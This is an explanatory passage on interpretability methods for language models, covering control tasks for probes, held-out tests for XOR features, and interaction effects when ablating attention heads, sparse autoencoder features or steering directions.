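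Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives each word a random label, the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Suppose a neural network probe is 95 percent accurate on parts of speech and 90 percent accurate on the random labels, while a linear probe scores 92 and 60 percent. The linear result is then better evidence about the model, because memorisation explains less of it. But random labels don't test whether a probe can compute an XOR. A closer control would train the probe on the XOR of two features whose XOR is of no use to the model. If the probe does equally well on that, its success on a meaningful XOR is weak evidence that the model computed it.

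Another check is to leave one combination of features out of training. For the staircase, the probe could be trained on the three cases in which at least one switch is down, then tested on the case in which both are up. OR and XOR give the same answers in the three training cases, so training doesn't favor XOR if the probe has to combine the switches itself. If the model has already computed XOR along its own direction, the probe may get the missing case right.

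This test is hard to pass, though. Suppose the activation is (h₁, h₂, sx), where x is +1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off, and s is the salience of the XOR relative to each switch. Taking the difference between the class averages gives a linear probe with weights (1, 1, 2s). With the threshold halfway between the two classes' average scores, the probe classifies the missing case correctly only if s exceeds about 1.22. Failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an XOR direction.

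Sometimes the choice of probe makes little difference to the conclusion. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe may solve the task on its own. In its experiments, nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones, but both showed the same pattern of differences between models and between layers.

### Changing two things at once

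None of these checks shows that the model uses what a probe reads. Interventions test this by changing an activation and observing the output. But changing one feature at a time can miss an interaction, which is

effect of changing both − effect of changing A alone − effect of changing B alone

If both staircase switches start down, flipping either one turns the lamp on, but flipping both leaves it off. In a system with a backup, by contrast, removing either part alone has no effect, but removing both makes the system fail. Someone who tested the parts separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

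An interaction between two parts relates three variables, the two parts and the output. A model of effects with terms for pairs of parts can therefore represent a lamp that depends on the XOR of two switches, while a pairwise summary of the switches and the lamp cannot.

Products inside a network create such interactions. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a small example. If one step multiplies x by y, adding δ₁ to x and δ₂ to y gives

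(x + δ₁)(y + δ₂) = xy + δ₁y + δ₂x + δ₁δ₂

Neither change alone produces the last term. The suggested remedy is to make the most effective change first, then remeasure the other effects.

Some attention heads in GPT-2 small, an older language model with 144 heads, act as backups for others. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes heads and measures how far the model's preference for the right name falls from its normal value of 2.57. Removing the three main heads for this task lowers it by only 0.28, because the backup heads remain. Removing all eleven main and backup heads together lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 predicted by adding up their separate effects. For a random set of eleven heads, the sum of the separate effects roughly matched the effect of removing them together.

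A group of heads can even help or do harm depending on whether other heads are intact. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced heads' activations with activations from a sentence that doesn't repeat a name. Earlier work had identified 26 heads that perform the task of choosing the right name. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered the preference for the right name by 1.44 when those 26 were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the 26 had already been replaced.

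Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of any set of components equals the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more. They also prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is zero if later layers respond linearly, and that otherwise its maximum size grows with the size of the changes. Experiments on very similar sentences may therefore miss this interaction. Tests on artificial networks built from simple programs, which researchers use to evaluate interpretability methods, may also miss it. The interaction was practically zero in 99 of 129 such networks.

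Measuring every interaction soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. Researchers found the backup heads by removing groups of heads they already suspected of doing the same job.

Testing a random sample of combinations and fitting a model to the results takes less computation. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, did this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into features of which only a few are active at once. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features and removed 384 of the 65,536 possible combinations, chosen at random. They used 256 of the results to fit two models, one that adds up the features' separate effects and one that also has a term for each pair. They tested the models' predictions on the remaining 128.

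They repeated this for six behaviours in each of three language models. Adding up the separate effects ranked the combinations almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including pairwise terms raised the average to 0.996, improved the ranking in all 18 cases, and helped more than including the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms. Most of these effects were therefore close to additive, and pairs explained much of the rest.

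Interactions mattered much more when Ma and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding features to change its behaviour. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions on 1,400 exam questions. Adding up the directions' separate effects left 64 percent of the variation in new combinations unexplained, and the rank correlation was only 0.59. Including pairwise terms raised the correlation to 0.78 but still left 39 percent unexplained. Part of that is estimation error, because they fitted the pairwise model's 137 coefficients to 512 combinations. The rest comes from interactions among three or more directions.
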